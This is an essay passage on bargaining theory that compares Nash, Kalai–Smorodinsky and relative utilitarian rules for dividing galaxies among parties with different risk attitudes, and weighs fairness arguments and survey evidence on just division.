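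A party could also take the more drastic step of changing its own values, though this too is conjecture. If the smoothly saturating party made itself linear, it would get half the universe instead of 4.6 per cent. Its satisfaction would rise from 99 to almost 100 per cent by its old values, provided it still used the galaxies as it once wanted, but would be only 50 per cent by its new ones. If the square root party did the same, its satisfaction would rise from 58 to 71 per cent by its old values but would again be 50 per cent by its new ones. A party that planned to change back afterwards would need a way to ensure that its linear self agreed.

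### Checking a claimed curve

Like spending records, a party's past demands can't establish what its curve is. To infer the curve from the demands, one also has to know the party's beliefs. If the alternative to a deal is a contest, a square root party that thinks it has a 71 per cent chance of winning will want half the universe for certain, and so will a linear party that thinks it has an even chance.

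Choices among gambles are better evidence, provided the gambles include the bad outcomes that Rausser and Simon found matter most. Suppose the logarithmic party is honest about every amount above 1 per cent of the universe, but claims that each galaxy in the first 1 per cent is worth no more to it than the next galaxy beyond that 1 per cent. This lie raises its share from 8.1 to 20 per cent. Gambles that always leave it with at least 1 per cent couldn't expose the lie. If all claims are concave, a party gains nothing by exaggerating only the value of galaxies beyond the share it would get by being honest.

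A party that misstates its values can easily pass a small test. To gain another hundredth of the universe at an equal split, a square root party would accept only about half as much risk of losing everything as a linear one. If an arbitrator offered that gain at a 1.5 per cent risk, only a linear party should want it, but a square root party pretending to be linear could accept it anyway. Doing so would lower its expected satisfaction by about 0.4 percentage points, far less than the 13 it gained by lying.

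A larger gamble could make lying unattractive. Suppose that whenever both parties claim to be linear, there is some chance that a coin toss for the whole universe replaces the equal split. Truly linear parties don't mind, since they value the toss and the split equally. A square root party would do better to be honest if the chance of a toss were above 63 per cent. For the logarithmic party, 29 per cent would be enough, and for the smoothly saturating party, about 2 per cent. Any chance at all would deter the capped party. This is only a sketch, and an arbitrator would need other gambles to deter smaller exaggerations. The arbitrator would also sometimes have to carry out the coin toss, leaving one party with nothing.

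Evidence may only narrow the range of a party's possible risk aversion. *Nash Equilibria in Optimal Reinsurance Bargaining* (2019), a study of how parties share insurance risks, lets each side choose how risk-averse to appear within a fixed range. Under Nash's rule, such a range still leaves some room for exaggeration. If tests showed only that a party's utility was *x*^*a* with *a* between 0.4 and 0.6, the party would claim 0.6 and get 37.5 per cent, even if the true value was 0.5.

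Whether verification helps the modest party depends on what would happen without it. If both parties could claim only concave utility functions, reliable tests would stop the modest party from securing an equal split by lying. The square root and logarithmic parties would lose about 13 points of satisfaction, and the capped party would lose nothing. But if an opponent could pretend to love risk, or if exaggerated claims might lead to a fight, a modest party could be much better off if both sides had to prove what they wanted.

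Making the tests voluntary might not protect a modest party's privacy for long. Linear parties would volunteer, since proof that they are linear helps them. An opponent could then infer that anyone who refused was modest. The least modest of those who refused would therefore want to take the test too, so that the opponent didn't assume they were as easy to satisfy as the rest. If the tests were cheap and accurate, this would continue until only the parties easiest to satisfy had any reason to refuse, and an opponent could identify them by their refusal.

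## Comparing other rules of division

Even when both parties have proved what they want, somebody has to choose the rule that turns their utility curves into shares. Two well-known alternatives to Nash's rule keep most of its axioms but treat the parties' utilities differently. These rules also leave each of the four modest parties with well under half the universe when it faces a linear opponent and both sides get nothing if the talks fail.

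### Equal satisfaction

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity axiom. It requires that if the available deals change so that one party can have more than before at every level of the other's satisfaction, that party does not end up with less.

Nash's rule can violate this. For example, a party might get 75 per cent of its satisfaction from the first quarter of the universe and 25 per cent from the rest, with utility rising linearly over each stretch. Against an opponent with linear utility, its Nash share is 25 per cent. If the party becomes easier to please, so that its utility rises linearly until 30 per cent of the universe satisfies it fully, the opponent could keep its 75 per cent and still leave the party more satisfied than before. But under Nash's rule the party's share rises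 to 30 per cent and the opponent's falls to 70 per cent.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of the most they could gain. When failure leaves both with nothing, they end up equally satisfied. If the modest party's utility *u* is 1 for the whole universe, its share against a linear opponent is the *x* at which

*u*(*x*) = 1 − *x*.

In the example, the opponent's share now rises from 75 to 77 per cent. The square root party gets 38 per cent of the universe, which leaves both sides 62 per cent satisfied. Under Nash's rule, the square root party was 58 per cent satisfied and its opponent 67 per cent.

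Being more risk-averse is still a disadvantage under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Rausser and Simon recount that the 1981 paper that proved the same result for Nash's rule also proved this one. When both parties' curves run from 0 to 1, the more risk-averse party's curve is higher everywhere in between, so that party matches its opponent's satisfaction with a smaller share.

The exception for parties that are only "almost globally" more risk-averse also applies under this rule. The party described earlier, whose utility is linear up to 1 per cent of resources and slightly more curved than a square root after that, gets 39 per cent, while the party with square root utility gets 38 per cent.

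### The largest total satisfaction

The relative utilitarian rule adds the two parties' satisfactions and picks the division with the largest total. The modest party receives galaxies as long as each one raises its satisfaction by more than it lowers its opponent's. The square root party therefore gets 25 per cent of the universe, which leaves it 50 per cent satisfied and its opponent 75 per cent satisfied.

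The table gives each party's share under the three rules, with its satisfaction in brackets.

| Curve | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 50% (50%) | 50% (50%) | Any share |
| Square root | 33.3% (58%) | 38.2% (62%) | 25% (50%) |
| Logarithmic | 8.1% (82%) | 14.2% (86%) | 7.2% (81%) |
| Smoothly saturating | 4.6% (99%) | 3.4% (97%) | 4.6% (99%) |
| Capped | 1% (100%) | 0.99% (99%) | 1% (100%) |

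The choice of curve affects a party's share much more than the choice of rule does. The square root party gets between 25 and 38 per cent, depending on the rule. Switching from the square root curve to the capped one lowers a party's share by at least 24 percentage points under all three rules.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule helps the square root and logarithmic parties because Nash's rule left them less satisfied than their opponents. It takes galaxies from the saturating and capped parties because Nash's rule left them more satisfied than their opponents. The capped party loses one percentage point of satisfaction while its opponent gains a hundredth of a point, which is a poor exchange unless equality is valuable in itself.

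Of these rules, the relative utilitarian rule gives the square root party the smallest share, but greater risk aversion can increase that share. Suppose the party stops wanting more once it has half the universe. This makes it more risk-averse, because capping a utility curve is a concave transformation. Its share stays at a third under the Nash rule and falls from 38 to 27 per cent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. Under the relative utilitarian rule, its share doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, because each galaxy now supplies a larger fraction of everything the party wants.

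That sensitivity can be excessive. If both parties value resources linearly, every division has the same total value, so the rule gives no answer when the parties are most likely to quarrel. If one party then loses interest in the last 1 per cent of the universe, the rule gives it the other 99 per cent. If its opponent then loses interest in the last 2 per cent, the opponent gets 98 per cent and the first party gets 2 per cent.

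### An arbitrator who doesn't gamble

Still, there is a serious argument for the relative utilitarian rule. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) derives it from axioms about how an arbitrator should treat risk.

Suppose two parties both want the Milky Way whole and have nothing else to bargain over. Both Nash's rule and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule prescribe a coin toss. But an arbitrator who follows expected utility theory values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, so the toss can't be better than both. Peitler concludes that an arbitrator who strictly prefers the toss doesn't meet the standard of rationality that economists apply to the parties.

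Two axioms express the idea. Under the first, an option that is among the best without lotteries must remain among the best when lotteries become available. Under the second, any lottery between two best options is also best. Peitler adds four more axioms: efficiency, scale independence, and weak forms of symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The last applies only if removing options leaves each party's best outcome unchanged. Only the relative utilitarian rule satisfies all six axioms.

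To see how the proof works, suppose the parties must choose between two plans. One leaves the first party fully satisfied and the second 60 per cent satisfied, and the other does the reverse. By symmetry and efficiency, both plans are best. They remain best when lotteries become possible, and every lottery between them is also best, with the same total satisfaction of 1.6. Any other bargain with a maximum total of 1.6, and the same best outcome for each party, fits inside this one, so by weak independence its best deals are those that reach 1.6. Under Nash's rule, neither plan remains best when lotteries become possible, because the product of satisfactions is 0.6 for either plan and 0.64 for a coin toss between them.

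Many people would say that the coin toss is fairer because it gives each side a chance. Peitler replies that they may be thinking of its other advantages. The parties might like the procedure itself, and a toss is a convenient way to break ties and prevents a biased arbitrator from favouring one side. To set these advantages aside, Peitler imagines a randomising device that may destroy the prize before assigning it. Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's would both select this device at any chance of destruction short of certainty. If the prize were the Milky Way, they would select a 99 per cent chance of destroying it to give each party a 0.5 per cent chance of getting it. The example is damaging, although somebody could value equal chances without accepting so great a risk to get them.

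Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association, whose arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 per cent of cases. This is weaker support, because one side in a commercial dispute usually has the better legal case, and that may not be true when two parties both want the Milky Way.

An arbitrator could apply the relative utilitarian rule without knowing either party's curve. In Peitler's procedure, each party proposes a deal and states how satisfied both parties would be with it. If the proposals match, the deal goes through. If they differ, the arbitrator takes the proposal with the higher total stated satisfaction, and each party in turn can accept it or gamble. A party that wins the gamble can choose any outcome it likes, and its chance of winning equals the satisfaction the proposal stated for it. If it loses, there is no deal.

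If a party's stated satisfaction is inflated, the gamble is better than the deal, so somebody will take the gamble. The square root party and its linear opponent could both propose a split of 25 to 75, with stated satisfactions of 50 and 75 per cent, and neither could gain by proposing anything else. This would prevent some of the lying that Nash's rule encourages, but it works only if the parties know each other's utility curves, which may be what they disagree about.

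### Nine hungry opponents

The three rules diverge much more when a modest party faces many linear opponents. The next table gives the modest party's share against nine of them, again with its satisfaction in brackets. The figures for Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule rest on the assumption that all ten parties end up equally satisfied.

| Curve | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Relative utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
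| Square root | 5.3% (23%) | 1.2% (11%) | 25% (50%) |
| Logarithmic | 1.2% (68%) | 0.0004% (11%) | 7.2% (81%) |
| Smoothly saturating | 2.5% (92%) | 0.12% (11%) | 4.6% (99%) |
| Capped | 1% (100%) | 0.11% (11%) | 1% (100%) |

The modest party now does very badly under equal satisfaction. The nine linear parties can't all get more than about a ninth of what they want, so the rule limits the modest party to the same fraction. Giving the modest party its full 1 per cent would reduce each of the other parties' shares by only a tenth of a percentage point.

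Under relative utilitarianism, the modest party's share is the same whether it faces one linear party or nine, because a galaxy adds the same amount to the total whichever linear party receives it. The rule still doesn't determine how the nine should divide the rest.

### Equal gains

The Kalai–Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian rules measure each party against its own best outcome, and Nash's rule gives the same division whatever units each party's utility is measured in, so all three can be applied without knowing whose stakes are larger. That knowledge is needed for rules that keep the parties' gains in a fixed ratio, such as one to one, which Kalai (1977) studied in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. Samet and Kalai (1985), in *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games*, extended the idea to larger groups in which some members can make deals without the others.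 They describe it as equal compensation for cooperating, measured in utilities that someone has compared between people.

The units of each party's utility are arbitrary, so "equal" has no meaning without that comparison. These rules are therefore not scale independent, unlike Nash's rule and Kalai and Smorodinsky's.

If each party's full satisfaction counts as an equally large gain, then equalizing gains also equalizes satisfaction, and the shares are the same as under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. But if giving everything to the utilitarian party counts as ten times as large a gain as giving everything to the square root party, the square root party must get about 90 per cent of the universe to keep the gains equal. The utilitarians therefore reduce their own share if they argue that the trillions of lives at stake make their gain larger.

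Requiring equal gains when one party is capped wastes most of the universe. The capped party can gain at most 1 unit, which takes 1 per cent of resources, and the utilitarians need 10 per cent to gain 1 unit. The other 89 per cent must either go to the capped party, which has no use for it, or be left unclaimed. Giving it to the utilitarians would help them and hurt nobody, but the gains would no longer be equal.

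One could use the same comparison to maximise the sum of gains. Peitler shows that this rule follows if one drops scale independence and restores Nash's independence axiom in full. The rule suits cases where the numbers have a real meaning. For example, if one person would pay $100 for an object and another $50, the first should get it. With the tenfold weight on the utilitarians' gains, the square root party's share falls to a quarter of 1 per cent. The capped party keeps its full 1 per cent, but would get nothing at any weight above a hundredfold.

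So the same judgement about stakes gives the square root party 90 per cent under one rule and 0.25 per cent under the other. People who want the bargain to reflect the stakes need a way to compare them, and also have to decide whether a party with more at stake should get more or less.

### Dividing resources before anyone bargains

A modest party could avoid all this if it owned its resources from the start. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) propose such a system for a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory gets an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that theory. The representatives can trade, but only if both sides benefit.

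In the main example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane wants to give away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. The two theories' representatives have nothing to offer each other, so she divides the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They note that the funder Open Philanthropy has used a broadly similar approach to allocate money between worldviews.

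Trade matters when the theories would otherwise work against each other. Suppose Jane is torn between total utilitarianism, which would fund fertility treatment, and anti-natalism, which opposes creating people and would fund contraception. If each spent half the money, their efforts would cancel out. Both assign some value to bed nets against malaria, so they agree to spend everything on those. Nash's rule still determines how to divide the gains from such a trade, but the fallback is now each side's own holding rather than zero.

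This protects the modest party because its risk aversion can no longer reduce what it starts with. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd gives the example of a person with 60 per cent credence in a theory with square root utility and 40 per cent in a linear one. If the theories bargain under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version of Nash's rule, with a lottery weighted by credence as the fallback, the square root theory gets only about half the money, whereas it keeps 60 per cent if it owns that share from the start.

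Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's influence should depend on its attitude to risk, and points out that a utility curve derived from choices between gambles need not measure how much better one outcome is than another. Like Yaari's theory, this argument helps a risk-averse party more than one with satiable values.

When the parties divide only identical galaxies and face no risk, no trade can make both better off. With equal endowments, each modest party therefore keeps its half, including the saturating party, which barely wants most of it.

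Trades become possible when timing or risk matters. Lloyd describes two theories that each receive 50 units of money now and 50 later. The first places most value on something that money can buy only now, and the second on something it can buy only later. Each scores 750 on its own scale if it spends its own money, but 1,100 if the first controls all the spending now and the second controls all of it later.

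For such trades, Lloyd replaces Nash's rule with one that uses only each side's ranking of the deals. Of the efficient deals that neither side would refuse, the rule selects the one that ranks as high as possible for whichever side ranks it lower. This works even for theories that reject expected utility. But it would be a strange way to divide a universe that nobody owned yet. Any party that always wanted more, including the saturating party, would get half. The capped party would get half of 1 per cent, because no efficient deal gives it more than 1 per cent.

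Lloyd also wants old contracts to be revised when new evidence arrives, so that a person isn't bound by the "dead hand" of past evidence. In one example, the theories bargain when there is a 20 per cent chance of receiving another 100 units of money, and they assign about 75 of those units to one theory's project. If the money arrives, Lloyd would give that project about 55, the amount the theories would have agreed to had they known the money was coming. The same principle would give Wei Dai's utilitarian delegates their votes back in the small universe. Between real parties, though, it would make insurance impossible, because a power that won the race could say that it would never have signed if it had known it would win.

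For things that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues consider a lottery in which each theory's chance of deciding equals the person's credence in it. Someone with 10 per cent credence that it is right to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would then push him with 10 per cent probability. One of the three finds this intuitively plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". Their alternative is to take whichever option the lottery would most probably select, which in this case is not to push him.

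### A surplus with nothing to spend it on

The capped party is an awkward case for endowments because it owns 50 per cent of the universe but wants only 1 per cent, which leaves it with 9.8 billion galaxies it has no use for.

Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a similar impasse within one person. George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car. The theory he finds most likely permits him either to buy it or to give the money to charity, while a more demanding theory requires him to give. The demanding theory's representative asks the other representative to give the money away but has nothing to offer in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that either use of the permissive theory's share is acceptable. By the same reasoning, the capped party may give its surplus to the utilitarians or leave it empty, and the utilitarians have nothing to trade for it.

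If the capped party gives away the surplus from its half, it ends up with 1 per cent of the universe and the utilitarians with 99, as under Nash's rule, except that the capped party has chosen this division. If it keeps the surplus, the utilitarians get only half the universe, when they could have had nearly all of it without leaving anyone worse off. The capped party might have a sensible reason to wait before giving the surplus away, such as doubt about whether it will always want so little. It could lend the galaxies out in the meantime, but it might not get them back in a usable state.

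A party that also cares about what happens elsewhere can trade its surplus for restrictions, so an endowment gets it better terms. The modest party in the earlier example gets half its utility from its own 1 per cent of the universe and half from a ban on creating suffering, which halves the value to its opponent of whatever the ban covers. When neither side had anything to fall back on, Nash's rule applied the ban to 50 per cent of the universe. If each side starts with half the universe, the rule gives the modest party's surplus to the opponent and extends the ban to 74 per cent. The modest party's satisfaction rises from 75 to 87 per cent, and its opponent's falls from 74 to 62 per cent.

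The outcome then depends on each party's initial endowment. Within one person, credences supply the shares, but separate parties have no equivalent number. If nine people in ten hold the capped values, equal endowments per person give them 90 per cent of the universe, though they want only 1 per cent, while equal endowments per moral view give each side half. Endowments protect a modest party only if something other than bargaining decides them. If the parties bargain over them under Nash's rule, with nothing to fall back on, the square root party starts with a third and the capped party with 1 per cent, the same shares they would get without endowments.

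## Judging whether the division is fair

Nash offered his solution both as what rational people should expect and as a fair bargain, and these claims need different evidence. In Maastricht, students with different attitudes to risk nearly always split a riskless €20 equally. This counts against the solution as a prediction but doesn't show that it would have been unfair. Even if bargainers always settled where Nash expected, an impartial arbitrator would still need a reason to recommend that division.

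Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2024), in *Bargaining via Weber's law*, support the prediction with a theory from psychology. Weber's law holds that people notice a change only if it is a large enough fraction of what they are used to, so someone carrying a heavy bag won't notice an extra coin. In the paper's model, bargainers tolerate small percentage losses of utility in the same way. If both tolerate only very small losses, their demands converge on a version of Nash's solution that favours the less tolerant one, or on the ordinary solution if they are equally tolerant. Direct experiments on whether the law holds for utility are lacking. Even if it does, this would only explain why people settle where they do. It wouldn't show that the division is fair, because tolerating smaller losses doesn't make someone deserve more.

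In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti defends Nash's solution as a recommendation. He starts from the Suppes–Sen principle, under which one outcome is better than another if, possibly after the parties swap places, everyone does at least as well in it and somebody does better. Combined with scale independence, this principle leads to Nash's solution without the disputed axiom about irrelevant alternatives.

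Suppose the square root party bargains with a linear opponent whose full satisfaction counts for 1.1 times as much as its own. An equal split is then worth 0.71 to the square root party and 0.55 to its opponent, while the Nash division is worth 0.58 and 0.73. Swapping the two Nash values gives 0.73 and 0.58, which are both higher than the equal split's 0.71 and 0.55. The Nash division beats any division with a smaller product of gains in this way under some choice of units, and no division beats it under any choice.

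But the only basis for the figure of 1.1 is that it produces this result. If the two parties' full satisfactions count equally, the Nash division gives 0.67 and 0.58 after the swap, and 0.67 is less than the 0.71 under the equal split. An arbitrator who thinks satisfaction is comparable between the parties can therefore accept the Suppes–Sen principle and still recommend an equal split.

The recommendation also depends on what happens if the talks fail. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) note that Luce and Raiffa, among others, criticised Nash's claim that his solution had moral force, and that the philosopher John Rawls thought the bargaining approach lacked a morally acceptable starting point. Yaari and Bar-Hillel discuss one possible starting point in which, if the talks fail, each party gets whatever could not benefit the other. The parties then bargain only over what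 they both want.

This would hurt the capped party, even though it sounds reasonable. That party can use only 1 per cent of the universe, so its opponent would own the other 99 per cent before the talks began. The two would then split the last 1 per cent equally, so the capped party would get half of what it wanted, despite wanting less than its opponent.

### The case for accepting a small share

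When both parties start with nothing, the capped party has little reason to complain, because its 1 per cent of the universe satisfies it completely. An arbitrator who insisted on equal shares would take 49 per cent of the universe from the other party, which has a use for it, and give it to a party that is already satisfied.

Economists test complaints of this kind by checking whether either party would rather have the other's share. Yaari and Bar-Hillel describe a method of division that always passes this test, in which everyone receives an equal part of everything and then trades at market prices. In a large enough society, it is the only method that never leaves a group preferring what another group of the same size received.

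The capped party's Nash share passes the test, since that party would be no happier with its opponent's 99 per cent. The smoothly saturating party would gain about one percentage point of satisfaction by swapping shares. The logarithmic party's satisfaction would rise from 82 to 99 per cent and the square root party's from 58 to 82 per cent, so both have a real complaint by this standard. However, any unequal division of a single good fails the test if the party with less still wants more, so someone who doesn't already favour equality might not accept the test.

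Both sides gain from the small share compared with having no deal, which is another argument for it but does little to show that the division is fair. If failing to agree leaves both sides with nothing, both would also gain from a deal that gave the logarithmic party a ten-thousandth of the universe, since that would make it 33 per cent satisfied. Hardly anyone would call that division fair just because both sides gained.

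### A rich and a poor bargainer

Suppose a rich person and a poor person can share $100 if they agree on a division, and get nothing otherwise. The rich person values each additional dollar equally. The poor person needs the first few dollars badly, so their utility is the cube root of what they receive. The Nash solution gives the rich person $75 and the poor person $25.

The poor person gets less because losing the deal would hurt them too much. Most people would think that needing the money is a reason to get more of it, or at least not a reason to get less.

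The same thing happens when the two people have identical values. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan consider people whose utility is the logarithm of their total wealth. Suppose one already has 50 units, the other has 5, and they have 1,000 more to divide. The Nash solution gives about 613 to the richer person and 387 to the poorer. An arbitrator who compared their utilities and maximised the total would instead give the poorer person 522.5, leaving both equally wealthy. Diminishing returns are a familiar argument for giving more to the poor, but under Nash's rule they lead to the richer person getting more.

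Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan predict a similar result in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In their model, the richer person gets 621 units when proposing and 604 when the poorer person proposes. They knew of no experiments that had systematically tested how players with different backgrounds make proposals.

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that a bargaining outcome isn't morally good just because a theory predicts it correctly. For example, a theory of bargaining may accurately predict the terrible wages that workers will accept when they would otherwise starve.

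A defender of Nash's rule can reply that the arbitrator's job was to settle the dispute given each side's position. If one person is desperate and the other isn't, the unfairness existed before the talks began, and the remedy is to change what happens without a deal. Taxes or unemployment benefits might help the workers more than a better formula for dividing profits. This is a reasonable defence of the rule as a way to settle disputes, but an arbitrator who recommends the result as just must also defend the starting positions.

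In the galaxy bargain, both parties may begin with nothing, so neither is rich. But the objection still applies if the party with square-root utility gets less because it is afraid of risk rather than because additional galaxies matter less to it.

Conceding galaxies to keep an opponent from walking away may be prudent for a risk-averse party, but it is a strange basis for saying that the opponent deserves them. The risk-averse party does get something in return, because a settled agreement ends its fear and that relief is worth a lot to it. But much of the danger it escapes is that the opponent will walk away.

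### What the numbers leave out

The economist John Roemer made a broader objection in *The mismarriage of bargaining theory and distributive justice* (1986). According to Scanlon's *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* (1986), Roemer concluded that a theory of justice needs information about which goods people are dividing, not only about how much utility the goods produce. In a later book, Roemer similarly objects that standard uses of bargaining theory leave out what resources are available and how people rank them.

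Suppose the modest party wants only the Milky Way, where ten billion of its members already live. Now suppose instead that nobody lives there and the party wants it for a sculpture park. If the utilities and the disagreement point are the same, Nash's rule gives the same division in both cases. But the people in the first case have a claim to their home that doesn't depend on how badly they want it or how well they negotiate.

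Negotiators can protect such claims by including them in the disagreement point. If the residents keep the Milky Way when the talks fail, they would not rationally agree to give it up without compensation. But somebody must first decide which claims to protect, and Nash's theory provides no way to choose them.

Roemer also questioned whether anyone could divide resources equally without equalising welfare. In his example, Andrea and Bob both eat corn, but Bob gets less utility from it than Andrea does because their endorphins, chemicals in the body that affect how people feel, differ. If endorphins count as a resource, an equal division of resources should compensate Bob. Roemer gave conditions under which the same reasoning extends to anything that affects a person's welfare.

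Applying this to galaxies might favour the resource-hungry party. Being easy to please would count as a resource that the modest party has in abundance, and the resource-hungry party might deserve extra galaxies for lacking it.

Scanlon replies that Roemer's conditions already assume that utility is what matters. He also gives the counterexample of people whose religion makes them feel guilty or imposes heavy burdens on them. A theory that equalised welfare would have to compensate them for their religion as though it were bad luck, but they accept these burdens because they think their religion is right. Total utilitarians likewise don't regard their values as a misfortune, so it would be odd to compensate them because those values are hard to satisfy, and just as odd to give the modest party less because it is easily contented.

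Scanlon would base claims on interests that people broadly share, such as food, shelter, education and the freedom to practise a religion. On this view, a party has to explain what interest is at stake and why others should recognise it, because a strong preference alone is a weak argument. In the galaxy bargain, shared interests might include safety and enough room to live by one's own values. These interests would support a secure minimum for the modest party, but it is much less clear what division of the remaining billions of galaxies they would support.

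### Expensive tastes

In his 1981 essay *What Is Equality?*, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued against giving people more just because they are harder to satisfy. If someone deliberately acquires a taste for champagne and becomes unhappy with beer, other people don't owe them a larger income. He thought fairness requires giving people equal resources, which they can spend as they choose.

By this argument, wanting every galaxy doesn't give anyone a claim to them. A party with modest wants also doesn't lose any of its share to one that wants more, just as a beer drinker doesn't have to give up income to a champagne drinker. If nobody has a prior claim, each party would start with half the galaxies.

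Total utilitarians have a good reply to the objection that their desire for galaxies is an expensive taste. They want the galaxies for the beings who would live there, and the claim belongs to those beings, much as a doctor who asks for more hospital beds is asking on behalf of patients.

This reply works best for beings who will exist whatever the parties agree. Most of the utilitarians' future people will exist only if the utilitarians get the galaxies, so if the modest party keeps a galaxy empty, nobody there will have a complaint. The utilitarians can say that a universe with more happy people is better even if nobody would have a complaint about their absence. But the modest party may reject that claim, since the parties were bargaining because they disagreed about which outcomes are best.

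The reply also doesn't justify the Nash division. Someone who wants endless shrines to themselves has the same linear utility curve as a total utilitarian, and gets the same 99 per cent of the universe when bargaining with the capped party. The happy lives can't be the reason for that share, because it would be just as large without them. An arbitrator who favoured the utilitarian because of those lives would have to treat the shrine-builder differently, which Nash's rule can't do. The arbitrator would also have to ask what the capped party would do with extra galaxies, since it might fill some of them with happy people too.

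### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Yaari and Bar-Hillel tested whether people think justice depends only on utilities. They asked applicants to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, mostly aged 18 to 23, how to divide fruit between two people called Jones and Smith. Each applicant had five minutes to answer one question at the end of the entrance examination.

In the basic problem, Jones and Smith have 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados to share and can't trade afterwards. They care about the fruit only as a source of "vitamin F", and each wants as much of it as possible. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams from each grapefruit and nothing from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado.

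Smith should clearly have all the avocados, so only the grapefruit are in question. If Jones gets eight and Smith gets four, both receive 800 milligrams. If Jones gets all 12, Jones receives 1,200 milligrams and Smith receives 600. The Nash solution from a starting point of zero gives Jones all the grapefruit, because 1,200 × 600 is greater than 800 × 800. Only 2 per cent of the 163 respondents chose this, while 82 per cent chose to equalise the vitamins.

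Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the numbers but changed what the numbers represented. In the version about tastes, Jones would pay up to $1 a pound for grapefruit and hates avocados, while Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either. In the version about beliefs, Jones thinks that only grapefruit contain the vitamin, Smith thinks that both fruits do, and nobody knows the truth. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also lowered Smith's number in some versions. The table gives the percentage of respondents who chose each division.

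| What the numbers describe | Smith's value per fruit (Jones's is 100 per grapefruit) | Equal benefit to both | Nash solution | Half of each fruit | Other divisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 50 | 82% | 2% | 8% | 8% |
| Tastes | 50 | 28% | 35% | 9% | 28% |
| Beliefs | 50 | 51% | 7% | 34% | 8% |
| Needs | 20 | 82% | 3% | 4% | 11% |
| Tastes | 20 | 6% | 47% | 12% | 35% |
| Needs | 9.1 | 38% | 12% | 17% | 33% |

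Respondents were much more willing to make up for a poor metabolism than for a lack of enthusiasm for the fruit. When Smith's body got only 20 milligrams from each fruit, 82 per cent gave Smith eight grapefruit so that Smith and Jones each received 400 milligrams. When Smith would pay only 20 cents a pound, just 6 per cent chose the same division, and nearly half gave Jones every grapefruit.

Even for needs, support for equalising the vitamins was limited. When Smith got only 9.1 milligrams from each fruit, doing so would have left Jones with two grapefruit, and only 38 per cent chose this. Another 27 per cent preferred to divide the grapefruit equally and give Smith all the avocados.

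This is good evidence that people don't judge a division by its utilities alone, but it is weaker evidence about modest parties. For both Jones and Smith, each extra useful fruit brought as much benefit as the last, and neither ever had enough. The survey therefore tested whether people think someone who benefits less from each unit should get more, rather than whether they think someone who soon has enough should get less. The support for the Nash solution in the problems about tastes is also ambiguous, because the same division produces the largest total benefit.

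Another pair of problems shows that agreeing on needs doesn't settle which division is fair either. In the new problem, grapefruit contain only vitamin F and avocados contain only vitamin G. Jones needs F, but can absorb each milligram of it only with half a milligram of G. Smith needs only G. The possible pairs of benefits are the same as in the basic problem, yet support for the Nash solution rose from 2 to 38 per cent, and support for equal benefits fell from 82 to 37 per cent. The comparison is imperfect because a design mistake left out one of the original options.

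Yaari and Bar-Hillel don't explain the difference in detail, but one possible reason is that Smith wants grapefruit only in the basic problem. In the new problem, the Nash solution gives each person six avocados and gives Jones all the grapefruit, so it looks like an equal split of the only thing both people want. In the basic problem, it gives Jones all the grapefruit even though Smith wants them too. A similar difference might affect how people judge the capped party's 1 per cent and the square root party's third, since only the square root party would still want more of what its opponent has.

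The respondents were mainly young, native-born Israelis, and the examination may have led some of them to look for a correct answer instead of a fair one. Yaari and Bar-Hillel got similar answers from economists and in informal settings, so the examination wasn't the only cause of the pattern. They concede that people might divide real fruit differently, but think considered answers may be better evidence about justice than behaviour.

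### Whether values are needs, tastes or beliefs

The survey raises the awkward question of whether each party's claim in the galaxy bargain rests on a taste, a need or a belief. A wish for shrines to oneself is a taste, and a wish for enough room to survive is a need. Total utilitarianism seems closest to a belief, since utilitarians think their view is true and that the modest party is wrong about what matters.

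People disagree about how much beliefs should count. In another of Yaari and Bar-Hillel's problems, an old man leaves exactly $1,000 to two sons who don't speak to each other. Reuben is sure the estate is worth $1,200, and Simeon is sure it is worth $800. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent gave each son $500. The other 48 per cent gave Reuben $600 and Simeon $400, so that each would think he had received half.

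Yaari and Bar-Hillel also describe an argument against profiting from somebody else's mistaken belief. Suppose Jones and Smith each start with half of the grapefruit and half of the avocados, but disagree about which fruits contain the vitamin. Smith offers three grapefruit for Jones's six avocados. Each believes the trade would make him better off. But Jones thinks avocados are worthless, so he also believes the trade would cut Smith's vitamins from 600 to 300 milligrams. If Jones cares about Smith, he should perhaps refuse.

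Utilitarians are in a similar position when the modest party accepts a single galaxy. By utilitarian standards, the modest party is giving up nearly everything of value for almost nothing. Utilitarians could answer that protecting people from their own considered values would be paternalistic, but this depends on the modest party having carefully considered its values. They could also say that they are not harming anyone, because they will put the galaxies to better use than the modest party would, but anyone confident of being right could say the same, including the shrine-builder.

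### Modest for now

Some parties may want little only because they have never thought about having more. Few people today have had reason to consider how much they would value a ten-billionth galaxy. Sen has argued that people who live with long deprivation can learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment is poor evidence that they have enough. Scanlon adds that social institutions shape what people want, so justice depends partly on whether those institutions gave them a good chance to form and revise their goals.

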